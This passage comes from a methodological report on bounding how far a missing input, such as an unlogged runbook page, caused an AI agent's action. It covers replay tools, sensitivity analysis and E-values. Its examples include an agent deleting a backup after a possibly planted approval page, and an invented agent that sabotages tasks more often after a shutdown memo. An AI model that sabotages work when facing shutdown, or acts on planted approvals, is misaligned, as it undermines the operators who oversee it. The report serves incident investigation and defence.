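Tian and Pearl similarly define the probability of sufficiency as the probability that the input would have produced the action in a case where both were absent. Of the 88 draws that do not end in deletion with filler, between 23 and 35 would end in deletion with the out-of-date page, and between 78 and 88 would with the approval.

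| What the missing page contained | Action rate | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval | 90% | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.89 to 1 |
| A description of the volume as out of date | 35% | 0.66 to 1 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| The neutral filler itself | 12% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the definition, because replacing a text with itself changes nothing. But a different harmless page with the same 12% rate could cause deletions on some draws and prevent equally many on others, so the formula allows any probability of necessity from 0 to 1.

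The lower limit can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio p1/p0. A risk ratio above 2 therefore guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, which is why some courts have used that ratio as a threshold. The ratio is about 2.9 for the out-of-date page and 7.5 for the approval. These figures treat the action rates as exact. Varying the baseline rate across its 95% confidence interval, from 8% to 17%, moves the lower limit for the out-of-date page from 0.77 to 0.51.

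### When the page did not arrive independently

Tian and Pearl use the term "exogeneity" for independent assignment. It holds in the re-runs because the investigators choose the text. It also holds in the original run if the page is the only thing missing from the record, because the model drew the random numbers for its decision after the page had arrived. It can fail if a second input is missing. For example, an unrecorded memory might have led the agent to look up this page and also made it more willing to delete things.

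An invented lawsuit in Tian and Pearl's paper, over a man who died after taking a drug, shows how much this can matter. In a randomised experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who were not, so the drug seems to explain only about an eighth of the deaths among its users. Among people who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. At the experiment's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

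Without exogeneity, experimental data alone leave the probability of necessity anywhere from 0 to 1, and so do observational data alone. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a similar limit for the probability that an input is both necessary and sufficient: observational data alone can lower the maximum but can never rule out zero. An investigator who suspects a second missing input should therefore combine re-runs with ordinary logged runs. Both sets must describe the same population, such as the same agent doing the same kind of maintenance work.

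### What "would not have happened" means for a model that samples

The probability of necessity compares two outcomes of the same random draw, one with the out-of-date page and one without it. A normal re-run draws new random numbers, so even millions of re-runs would leave the range for this probability at 0.66 to 1.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish pathwise replays, which keep the original randomness, from replays that compare rates over many runs. A pathwise replay could in principle answer the question directly, but it was unavailable on the one hosted service they tried. Its answer could also depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, because two methods with identical action rates may disagree about what a given draw would have produced with a different page.

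An alternative question is what would have happened if the agent had received filler and drawn new random numbers. The probability of no deletion is then 88% whatever the missing page contained, even if it was the filler itself. This number therefore reflects chance in the new draw and cannot measure the page's contribution. Tian and Pearl warn that their approach assumes stable background conditions and fits poorly where randomness is intrinsic, as in quantum mechanics. A model's random numbers come from software and could be stored, so the concern about intrinsic randomness does not apply to agents. But when nobody stored them, the answer is a range because the question is about one run whose random numbers are unknown.

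### Combining the possible pages

The investigators do not know which page the agent read, so they have to combine the rows of the table. The probability of necessity is 0 if the page was the filler and could be as high as 1 if the page called the volume out of date. With only these three candidates, values between 0 and 0.66 would be impossible. But pages with weaker hints that the volume was no longer in use could have action rates of 15% or 20%, which makes those values possible too. The combined range is therefore 0 to 1, the same as before the investigators ran any tests.

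Although this range is uninformative, the calculation is still useful because it shows where the uncertainty comes from. If the investigators knew that the page contained an approval, the range would be only 0.11 wide. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the page's text, so money is better spent on recovering an old version of the runbook than on further re-runs. The table also supports conditional statements that both sides can accept, such as that if there was an approval, it was very probably necessary.

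An empty range also exposes unsupported claims. If a report puts the chance that the page caused the deletion at 70%, that number must rest on an assumption about what the page contained, because the evidence alone can't produce it. The assumption may be reasonable, and investigators can assign weights to the possible pages, but they have to state and defend those weights in the report.

### Assuming that the page never prevents the action

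Tian and Pearl show that the range for a known page narrows to a single number under one further assumption, monotonicity, which means that the input never prevents the action. In the backup case, the 12 draws that end in deletion with filler would then all be among the 35 that end in deletion with the out-of-date page, so the probability of necessity for that page is exactly 0.66. It is 0.87 for the approval, and 0 for any harmless page that leaves the rate at 12%.

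These are the lowest values in each range. Assuming monotonicity can therefore help the page's author, but it can't help someone who blames the page. An investigator who only needs to show that the page was probably necessary can rely on the lower limit, which holds even without that assumption.

For agents, the assumption is often doubtful. A page that calls a volume out of date might also mention the approval procedure, reminding the agent to ask in some runs where it would otherwise have deleted the volume. An approval that looks forged could make a model suspicious, especially if its developer trained it to resist instructions planted in documents. A long page might distract the agent from the deletion. Any change to the text can also alter the model's reasoning from the first token, so that a random draw that led to deletion with filler no longer does so with the page.

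Tian and Pearl give a partial test of monotonicity. If ordinary runs contain either the page or something equivalent to filler, monotonicity implies that their action rate lies between the rate when every run gets filler and the rate when every run gets the page. If the agent deletes the volume in 9% of ordinary runs but in 12% of re-runs with filler, then either the page sometimes prevents deletions or the re-runs do not represent ordinary use. A simpler check is to insert the page into several recorded contexts and see whether it lowers the action rate in any of them, since monotonicity fails wherever it does. Passing either test does not prove monotonicity, because the page can prevent some deletions while causing more than it prevents.

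Investigators can assume monotonicity while allowing some cases to violate it. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, sets a maximum share of cases that may violate an assumption and calculates how the range changes as that maximum grows. Duarte's example is a message encouraging people to vote, which might annoy a few recipients so much that they stay at home.

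Each draw in 100 on which the out-of-date page prevents a deletion reduces the overlap between the two groups by one draw, which raises the probability of necessity by 1/35, or about 0.03. If the page prevents deletions on at most 5 draws in 100, the probability of necessity is between 0.66 and 0.80. If the limit is 12 draws, the most that the baseline rate allows, the upper bound is 1 again.

### Automated bounding

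These formulas handle one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no action. A real run may have several missing inputs that affect each other over many steps, and Tian and Pearl concede that their measures are too crude for processes with several stages. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) presents autobounds, a program that derives the bounds automatically. The user states a causal question, the available data and whatever assumptions seem defensible. The program searches all the causal models that fit the data and assumptions, and reports the lowest and highest answers.

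The program reproduces Manski's range in a standard problem with missing outcomes, and it can give a narrower range when the user knows more about the causes. In one simulation where both the treatment and the outcome were missing for some people, Manski's method placed the average effect between −0.72 and 0.40. Given the causal diagram as well, the program eventually narrowed the answer to the true value, −0.25. A diagram of how an agent's records go missing might help in the same way. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) finds that even an incomplete diagram can narrow the bounds on necessity and sufficiency.

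Autobounds can also detect some false assumptions. In another simulation, Duarte and colleagues imposed a false monotonicity assumption. A standard estimator returned an effect of −0.74, about double the true −0.36, and gave no warning that the assumption was false. Autobounds reported that no causal model could fit both the data and the assumption.

The main obstacle is the number of ways an action can depend on its inputs. With one yes-or-no input there are four: the action always happens, never happens, happens only with the input, or happens only without it. With two inputs there are 16, and with five about 4.3 billion. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that no known method solves every such problem quickly. Their program can stop early and still give a valid range, though a wider one than necessary. But *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*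 (2026) warns that methods of this kind may fail to converge on complex problems.

Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, works out when a causal diagram reduces the search for bounds to a single linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The result covers diagrams in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes. Bellot's software, partialid, offers monotonicity as an optional setting, so an investigator can see how much of a conclusion depends on it.

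A newer approach replaces the search with a trained neural network. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) generated large numbers of artificial causal systems and trained a network to estimate the possible answers directly from data. On systems with two yes-or-no variables and 400 observations, the network took about 25 milliseconds to produce ranges as narrow as an older sampling method produced in 1.5 seconds. Its ranges are guaranteed to contain the truth only as the amount of data grows without limit. In a test with three variables and 10 observations, its nominal 95% ranges covered the truth 90% of the time. The largest systems tested had three variables, so the method is far from ready for an agent's run.

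All of these programs work with variables that take a limited number of values, but a runbook page is free text. Before using one of the programs, an investigator has to sort the possible pages into categories such as "approval" and "out of date", and the program then treats every page in a category alike. If an approval signed by a named manager led to deletion in 95% of runs and an unsigned comment saying "fine to remove" in only 40%, a bound calculated for approvals in general could be wrong for the page the agent read.

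## Re-running the agent with candidate inputs

To find out what difference a missing page could have made, investigators need to know how often the agent takes the action in question for each text the page might have contained. Testing whole texts is better than testing broad categories, which can hide differences between pages. The procedure below combines parts of published replay tools with steps derived here.

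### Restoring the decision

The investigators first rebuild everything the model received before the missing page: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages, in their original order. They load the same model version with the same sampling settings. They then insert a candidate text where the page was, inside the labels the scaffold normally puts around a tool result, and run the model to generate its next action. If that action is the deletion, they count it and stop the run before the tool carries it out. In the backup case, the deletion came in the first model call after the page, so each run needs only one call. When several steps separate the missing input from the action, the investigators must also supply tool results for those steps.

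A restored setup may differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a software environment at 24 points and restored it. They used a fixed script in place of a model, and tools that failed at random. The five copies restored from each point always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the error. The saved state had left out the random number generator's current position, and adding it removed every difference.

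Investigators should therefore compare re-runs with recorded behaviour. They can restore the agent to several dozen earlier decisions for which the trace holds the full context, and check how often it takes the recorded action. A very low match rate suggests that the setup lacks something the original agent had.

### Choosing the candidates

The candidates come from the admissible contents, and each surviving record can narrow that set. If a backup preserves the retrieval index as it stood that day, only pages in that index qualify. If the trace also gives a document number, only versions of that document qualify. Token counts put the runbook page at about 740 tokens, which narrows the set further.

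The number of candidate inputs also depends on the tool. If a status check can return only "active", "retired" or an error, the investigators can test every admissible output, but a web search can return almost anything. Later records may also narrow the candidates. For example, if the agent went on to quote a ticket number that appears nowhere else in the trace, the unlogged page probably contained it.

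Investigators need evidence to exclude a text from the candidate inputs. If they left out approvals because nobody remembers writing one, they would be assuming part of what they are trying to find out.

The neutral filler should be about as long as the page. A much shorter filler changes the length of the context as well as its content, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp include placebo texts of matching length among their proposed tests. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against instructions planted in tool results, makes a similar comparison while an agent is working. It re-executes a step without side effects, using either the original tool result or a sanitised version. It then repeats both tests with the user's request masked, which can show whether the tool result would produce the action on its own.

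### Counting the runs

The baseline's 95% confidence interval, about 8% to 17% after 200 runs, would shrink to roughly 10% to 14% after 1,000 runs if the deletion rate stayed the same. If a candidate input leads to no deletions in 300 runs, that is good evidence that its true deletion rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. An agent that deletes the volume in 1% of runs would get through 300 runs without a deletion about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

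A single recorded outcome is weak evidence of how often an agent would reach that outcome. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored runs of a simulated back-office agent to the point before its first irreversible action, replayed that action, and let the agent continue from there, five times per run. Of 65 runs that had originally succeeded, 24 succeeded in fewer than four of the five restarts.

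Testing many candidates can also make a harmless one look influential by chance. Suppose the investigators try 100 harmless pages, each with a true deletion rate of 12%, and run each one 20 times. There is a 93% chance that at least one page leads to deletion in six or more of its 20 runs, an observed rate of at least 30%. The investigators should use such short tests only to pick out candidates, and then measure those again with fresh runs.

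### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* is an open-source tool that automates much of this work for runs with complete traces. The user supplies a rule that scores each outcome from 0 to 1 and chooses one of five ways to change a step:

| Operation | What it changes | Possible use when an input is missing |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Draws the action again from the same context | Measures variation due to chance |
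| do_action | Forces a chosen action | Tests whether a recorded action, such as writing a plan, mattered |
| do_observation | Replaces a tool result | Inserts a candidate page |
| do_context | Edits the history | Inserts a candidate memory or instruction |
| do_policy | Switches to another model from that step on | Compares a replacement model with the original |

To find where a run went wrong, the tool goes through the steps one at a time. For each step, it keeps the earlier actions as recorded, resamples that step's action and lets the agent continue. It reports a confidence interval for the rate of bad outcomes and another for the change from the original run.

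Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can look important. Suppose an agent reads a ticket at step 1, decides to delete a volume at step 2 and issues the command at step 3. When step 2 is redrawn, the agent deletes the volume in 12% of runs. Redrawing step 1 also gives 12%, because the agent has to make the step 2 decision again. Redrawing step 3 gives 100%, because by then the agent always follows through. The tool therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically detectable effect, here step 2, and labels it the point of commitment.

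The result of this rule depends on the number of runs. If the agent changes its decision at step 3 in 2% of runs, 50 runs will usually be too few to detect the change, but 1,000 runs will move the point of commitment to step 3. Investigators can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to count.

The tool needs the exact context at each step, so when a page is missing, the investigators have to repeat the analysis for every candidate page, and the answer may change. If the page is neutral filler, deciding again prevents the deletion in 88% of runs. If the page contains an approval, deciding again prevents it in only 10%, which suggests that the agent was largely committed to the deletion once it had read the page.

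Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong together. For these, the tool uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who act jointly. It averages how much fixing each step at its recorded action adds to the chance of a bad outcome, across the different orders in which the steps could be fixed.

In one of the paper's synthetic tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The known total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If neither step is fixed, the outcome is bad in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs. Fixing one step at its recorded error raises this to 30%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. Each step therefore adds 0.21 if it is fixed first and 0.70 if it is fixed second, an average of 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, about zero for an irrelevant third step, and 0.909 in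 total. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, well above the true total.

With many steps, there are too many orders to try them all, so the tool samples orders at random within a set limit. In the other synthetic test, which had three steps, the tool correctly identified the middle one as decisive. These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is known, but the paper has no comparable test on a real agent.

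### DoVer and CausalFlow

*DoVer* and *CausalFlow* look for a change that turns a failed run into a success. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model guess what went wrong, edits the agent's plan or instructions at that point, and resumes the run three times from a saved checkpoint. It counts the guess as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agent mostly follows the edit but makes little or no progress. On an easier set of research tasks, it validated 35% of guesses and refuted 24%. On two harder sets, it validated only 15% to 16%, and 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agent did not carry out the edited instruction.

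The validation rule does not compare edited runs with unedited ones, so a useless edit can pass by chance. If an agent succeeds on 30% of retries without any edit, a useless edit would pass 22% of the time. Canale and Soulis correct for this by also replaying the agent's original action from the same point and subtracting that success rate. In the backup case, the neutral filler provides the comparison.

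*CausalFlow* tried up to three replacements for each step and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%. It could execute the altered programs in coding tasks, but in web research tasks a language model predicted whether the altered run would succeed. The researchers checked samples of those predicted repairs by hand and confirmed 91% on one benchmark and 86% on another. These predictions may be accurate enough for generating training data, but an investigator who needs to know how an agent responds to a page should run the agent on that page.

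Both methods are designed for debugging, and a change that would have prevented a failure may be unrelated to its cause. Adding a warning just before the deletion might have saved the backup, but that would not show what the missing page contained or what effect it had.

### What a search cannot rule out

Testing candidates gives an inner range, from the lowest to the highest action rate among the admissible texts tested. If harmless text gives 12% and an approval gives 90%, the full range extends at least from 12% to 90%, apart from sampling error. An outer range is certain to include the rate for every admissible text. The distinction matters most when a search finds no text that raises the rate much. If a developer tests 500 pages and none raises the deletion rate above 20%, an untested page could still raise it to 95%.

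The result of a search also depends on who or what proposes the candidates. In CausalFlow, the language model that proposes repairs can see the correct answer to the task, although its instructions forbid using the answer directly. Withholding the answer cut the repair rate on one web research benchmark by 21 percentage points. With weaker proposals, some steps that seemed responsible would not have seemed so.

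Random sampling can support a claim about most texts. If investigators draw 300 pages at random from the index and none raises the action rate, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the pages do. In an index of 5,000 pages, however, almost 50 could still raise it.

If the model's weights are public, investigators can screen far more texts. Qian and colleagues calculate the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action, and measure how much it rises as each piece of context is added. They demonstrated this only with logged text, on eight constructed runs of Llama 3.1 70B, but the same calculation could rank thousands of candidate pages for testing. Because the calculation scores the exact wording of the recorded action, it may miss a page that makes the agent delete the volume with a slightly different command.

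Testing more texts can widen an inner range, but it gives an outer range only if the investigators test every admissible text. Otherwise, the outer range has to come from facts about the system. For example, if the deletion tool rejects any request without an approval code, and the agent could have gotten the code only from the page, then a page that lacked the code could not have led to a successful deletion. For a page that anyone could edit freely, the only safe outer range is close to 0% to 100%.

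### When the re-run differs from the original

Identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely next token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together, and that the size of the batch can change how the hardware does the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a fix from Thinking Machines Lab that produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%. Investigators cannot apply such a fix on a hosted service. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of four comparisons matched, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled.

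Exact repetition matters mainly for questions about a single random draw. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) answers such questions by reusing the random numbers behind an agent's original choices with an edited prompt. When measuring how often an agent takes an action, random variation averages out over many runs, although the hardware may still affect close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly with running conditions, while those near 0 or 1 hardly change.

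*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on replaying coding agents to train them, warns that taking more samples cannot generally remove a consistent shift caused by imperfect replay. A simulated tool could cause such a shift if it never returns errors that are common with the real tool.

Recorded tool results also soon stop matching the agent's actions after a change. In an experiment with a web agent, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option the agent had chosen and let the agent continue. One step later, the altered and original runs chose the same action only 28% of the time. Investigators therefore need a working copy of the environment to answer questions that span several steps. A log of messages is rarely enough to build one. Ma and colleagues could not resume the runs in two published collections of failures and had to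 generate new failures with saved checkpoints. Causal Agent Replay does not support real tools with side effects, and its demonstrations use simulated tools.

If the provider has retired the model, the investigators can only test a substitute. They would first check its decisions against those in the old model's complete traces. Close agreement on similar maintenance decisions would justify some confidence in the substitute's rates, but if agreement is poor, the re-runs would provide little evidence about the incident.

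### Working back from the agent's output

Researchers have also tried to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's response. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, from the response to the prompt. The model exactly recovered about 65% of short prompts from the responses of a small Qwen model, but only 17% from those of Llama 2 7B. Because many prompts lead to similar responses, the method can produce several candidate prompts for one response.

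Longer prompts are much harder to recover. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, even with eight outputs for each, though a language model scored the reconstructions 94% for meaning. In the backup case, the page was about 740 tokens long and the agent's next output was little more than a deletion command, which contains far too little information to recover the page's wording. A reconstruction could also get the general meaning right but miss the one line that granted approval.

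*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) uses a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it generates text, to infer a list of the instructions it had received. The method scored 0.754 out of 1 on a measure that rewards complete lists and penalises invented instructions, while the next best method scored 0.532. But someone has to save the activations as the model runs, because investigators would need the missing text to recompute them later.

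For most investigations, a more practical use of the output is to compare candidate inputs by how often each leads the agent to reproduce what it originally wrote.

### Weighting the candidates

Suppose no copy of the missing page survives, so the investigators classify other pages in the runbook. They find that 90% are neutral, 9% describe a volume as out of date and 1% contain an approval (invented figures). If the missing page was a random draw from pages like these, 10,000 repetitions of the incident would on average give these results:

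| Page | Runs | Deletions | Deletions that needed the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9,000 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Out of date | 900 | 315 | 207 to 315 |
| Approval | 100 | 90 | 78 to 88 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,485 | 285 to 403 |

The overall deletion rate is 14.85%. The page made the difference in 285 to 403 of the 1,485 deletions, or 19% to 27%. The share is 19% under monotonicity, the assumption that the page never prevents a deletion, and could be as high as 27% without it. Both figures assume that a neutral page has exactly the same effect as the filler on every draw.

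The deletion is itself evidence about the kind of page that preceded it. Approvals make up 1% of all pages but 6% of those that precede a deletion, and the share of out-of-date pages rises from 9% to 21%. The agent's words could shift these shares much further. Suppose the agent remarked, as it deleted the volume, that nobody needed it any more. In re-runs, such a remark accompanies 5% of deletions after a neutral page, 80% after an out-of-date page and 20% after an approval. That gives 54 deletions with the remark after neutral pages, 252 after out-of-date pages and 18 after approvals, so 78% of deletions with the remark followed an out-of-date page.

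Without such a remark, the 19% depends heavily on how common approvals are. It reaches 50% only if about 12.7% of pages contain an approval, with the neutral share reduced to match. The overall deletion rate is then 24%, twice the baseline, so half of the deletions would not have happened with filler. Without monotonicity, the upper limit reaches 50% when about 7.9% of pages contain an approval.

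A share of 1% may be too low for this incident. When an agent looks for instructions about a particular volume, the page it finds is more likely to discuss removing that volume than a page picked at random from the runbook. The investigators would do better to count only pages about volumes that someone planned to remove. If one in eight of those pages contained an approval and the other assumptions stayed the same, the chance that the page made the difference would be about even.

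## How strong a missing input would have to be to overturn the finding

Investigators can test candidate texts only if the model still runs and they can narrow down what the missing input might have contained. If the provider has retired the model, or the missing text came from an open web search, they can use sensitivity analysis instead. They leave the text unspecified and look for the tipping point, the weakest influence that would overturn their finding.

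In an invented example, a company has logs of 2,000 runs of an agent whose model is no longer available. In 1,000 of these runs, the trace contains a memo announcing that the agent will soon be shut down. The agent sabotaged its task in 120 (12%) of the runs with the memo and 30 (3%) of the 1,000 runs without it, which gives a risk ratio of 4 (95% confidence interval 2.71 to 5.91). The analysts conclude that the memo provokes sabotage.

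However, the traces don't include instructions that managers sent through a separate channel. A manager who is closing a project might send the agent both the memo and an order to take old services offline, and carrying out that order could look like sabotage. The memo would then be correlated with the apparent sabotage without causing it.

### Cornfield's condition and the bounding factor

Two numbers describe how much such an instruction could distort the comparison. Let a be the factor by which it multiplies the action rate, and let b be how many times more common it is in runs with the memo than in runs without it. Suppose for now that the memo has no effect, and that the agent sabotages its task at rate r without the instruction and at rate a × r with it. If a share s of the memo runs contain the instruction, a share s/b of the other runs do. The average rates are then:

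rate with the memo = r × (1 + s(a − 1))

rate without the memo = r × (1 + s(a − 1)/b)

Dividing the first by the second removes r. If a and b are both above 1, the result grows with s, so it is largest when every memo run contains the instruction (s = 1). That maximum is the bounding factor:

B = ab/(a + b − 1)

B is always smaller than both a and b, and it approaches either one as the other grows without limit. A hidden instruction can therefore produce a risk ratio of 4 by itself only if it multiplies the action rate by more than 4 and is more than 4 times as common in the memo runs. This is Cornfield's condition. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reproduces the original 1959 statement, which covered only b. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) credits Schlesselman with the matching condition on a.

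The ratio b is easy to calculate the wrong way round. Fisher supported his genetic theory with data on twins, in which smoking habits differed in 51% of fraternal pairs and 24% of identical pairs. Schield sets this ratio of about 2 against the required 9, but points out that Fisher was comparing smoking between genetic groups, whereas the condition compares genes between smokers and non-smokers. The two ratios can differ. For example, suppose half of all runs include the memo, and the instruction appears in 60% of those runs and 20% of the others. Then b is 3, but the memo is only 2.25 times as common in runs with the instruction (75%) as in runs without it (33%).

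The derivation above assumes a single yes-or-no instruction and a memo with no effect. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same factor, B, works without either assumption. The missing input may have any number of versions or combine several inputs, and it may affect the agent differently when the memo is present. In this general form, a is the ratio of the highest action rate to the lowest across all versions of the missing input, taking the larger of the values with and without the memo. Similarly, b is the largest ratio of any version's share of the memo runs to its share of the other runs. The proof reduces all the versions to a mixture of two, the ones with the highest and lowest action rates. The true risk ratio is therefore at least the observed ratio divided by B.

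The phrase "without assumptions" in the paper's title applies to conditional statements of the form "if hidden inputs explain the whole ratio, then a and b must be at least a certain size." Saying that a and b are smaller than that is an assumption. Treating the corrected ratio as an effect of the memo also requires assuming that the recorded features and the hidden factor together include every common cause.

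If a free-text page appears in only one run, and that run has the memo, b is infinite because the page's share of the runs without the memo is zero. Analysts have to sort the texts into categories to get a useful value of b, as they do for the automated bounding programs.

### Explaining all or part of the ratio

Suppose the hidden instruction is three times as common in the memo runs and multiplies the sabotage rate by 4.8. The 4.8 would have to come from experiments on similar agents. With these values, B is 4.8 × 3/6.8, or 2.12. Dividing the observed ratio by 2.12 gives a true ratio of at least 1.89. Dividing the confidence interval by 2.12 gives 1.28 to 2.79, so the memo still appears to increase sabotage.

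If a = 4.8, the instruction can explain the whole ratio only if it is at least 19 times as common in the memo runs as in the others, because b must be at least 4 × (4.8 − 1)/(4.8 − 4) = 19. For example, the instruction could appear in every memo run and in one of every 19 other runs, with sabotage in 12% of runs with the instruction and 2.5% of runs without it. The runs without the memo would then average 3% sabotage, as observed, even though the memo has no effect.

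A much weaker instruction could still change a finding of fault. By the formula 1 − 1/RR, a ratio of 4 implies that at least 75% of the sabotage in the memo runs would not have happened without the memo. At a corrected ratio of 1.89, that minimum falls to 47%. With the instruction that is three times as common, the memo still has a clear effect, but there is no longer a guarantee that it was probably necessary for a given act of sabotage. That guarantee requires a corrected ratio of at least 2.

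| The instruction multiplies the action rate by | Times as common to explain the whole ratio | Times as common to bring the lower confidence limit to 1 | Times as common to bring the ratio down to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 19 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |

Before reporting a tipping point, analysts should say which conclusion they are testing and compare similar runs. For example, if the trace records the type of task, they can calculate the ratio separately for each type and then consider only hidden inputs that differ between runs of the same type.

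The same questions are harder to answer with percentage-point differences. The sabotage rate is 9 points higher in the memo runs. If a single yes-or-no instruction explained this, the difference in how common the instruction is between runs with and without the memo, multiplied by its effect on the sabotage rate, would have to equal 0.09. At least one of those two quantities would then be 30 points or more. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) extends this reasoning to hidden factors with more than two versions. Their later paper shows that these conditions weaken as the number of versions grows, while the bounding factor stays the same. A missing page can have any number of versions, so ratios suit it better.

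### The E-value and its critics

The E-value reduces the tipping point to a single number by assuming that a and b are equal. Setting both to x gives x²/(2x − 1) = RR, and solving for x gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced the name E-value for the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the supposed cause and the outcome to explain the association away. For the 2,000 runs, the E-value is 4 + √12, or 7.46. For the lower confidence limit of 2.71, it is 4.86.

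At least one of a and b must reach the E-value, but that is not enough. An instruction with a = 8 and b = 5 meets Cornfield's condition, and 8 exceeds the E-value of 7.46, but the bounding factor is only 3.33, so the instruction cannot produce a ratio of 4.

Ding and VanderWeele use the same formula to strengthen the case against Fisher's gene. In a study by Hammond and Horn, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 could not fully explain this, even though it would meet Cornfield's condition. Its bounding factor is 5.63, which leaves smoking with a risk ratio of at least 1.91. If the gene's two ratios were equal, each would have to be about 21 to explain the whole association.

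Critics object that the E-value adds nothing to the risk ratio. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) point out in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* that the two are almost linearly related. For ratios of 2 or more, the E-value is very nearly 0.5 less than twice the ratio. A ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.41, a ratio of 4 gives 7.46 and a ratio of 10 gives 19.49. They also argue that no general rule can say when an E-value is small enough to cause concern.

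Another worry is that E-values are so easy to calculate that researchers may use them to dismiss hidden factors too readily. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) compared 69 papers that reported E-values with 69 similar papers that did not. Of the papers with E-values, 44 concluded that hidden factors were unlikely to affect their results. Few concluded that hidden factors threatened their results, and the E-values in those few overlapped with the E-values in the more confident papers. A separate example is *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a medical paper on pregnancy complications, which describes an E-value of 1.73 as showing a "moderately robust" association, although that E-value corresponds to a risk ratio of only about 1.2.

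In their reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020), VanderWeele and Mathur accept that researchers misuse E-values but blame poor reporting. They note that 52 of the 69 papers without E-values did not discuss hidden factors. They have never proposed a cut-off, and say researchers should judge each E-value against the factors already measured and those known to be missing. They recommend that researchers name specific hidden factors, compare the E-value with measured associations, and always report the E-value for the confidence limit too. This last step matters because at least a quarter of the papers that dismissed hidden factors had an E-value of 1 for the confidence limit, meaning the interval already included no effect. VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that researchers mainly report large E-values, and want journals to require some form of sensitivity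 analysis.

These replies answer the charge of misuse, but they do not show that one number is better than two, and for agents one is usually worse. Experiments on a similar model can give some idea of a, while deployment records may limit b by showing which teams sent which instructions. Because a and b depend on different evidence, analysts have little reason to assume they are equal, so a table like the one above is more useful.

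A large E-value is also less reassuring for an agent than for a disease. Vandenbroucke, in a commentary that Schield quotes, explains that a hidden factor could still account for a ninefold risk, but a likely candidate is hard to think of. Few factors in medicine multiply a risk by nine, but an instruction to an agent can easily do so. In the case of the deleted backup, an approval multiplied the deletion rate by 7.5. An analyst who relies on a high E-value therefore needs evidence that such an instruction was not much more common in one group of runs than in the other. VanderWeele and Mathur add that when there are several hidden factors, even a large E-value provides little evidence of causation. Traces that leave out all message content are likely to hide several factors.

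Odds ratios can make a result look more robust than it is. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends putting an odds ratio directly into the E-value formula if the outcome occurs in fewer than 15% of cases, and taking its square root first if the outcome is more common. The 2,000 runs have an odds ratio of 4.41, which would give an E-value of 8.29 if used directly, compared with 7.46 from the risk ratio. Analysts who have the counts can avoid this problem by using the risk ratio. For those with only odds ratios, *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) derives a version of Cornfield's condition and several sharper bounds that combine both numbers.

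### Tan's and Rosenbaum's models

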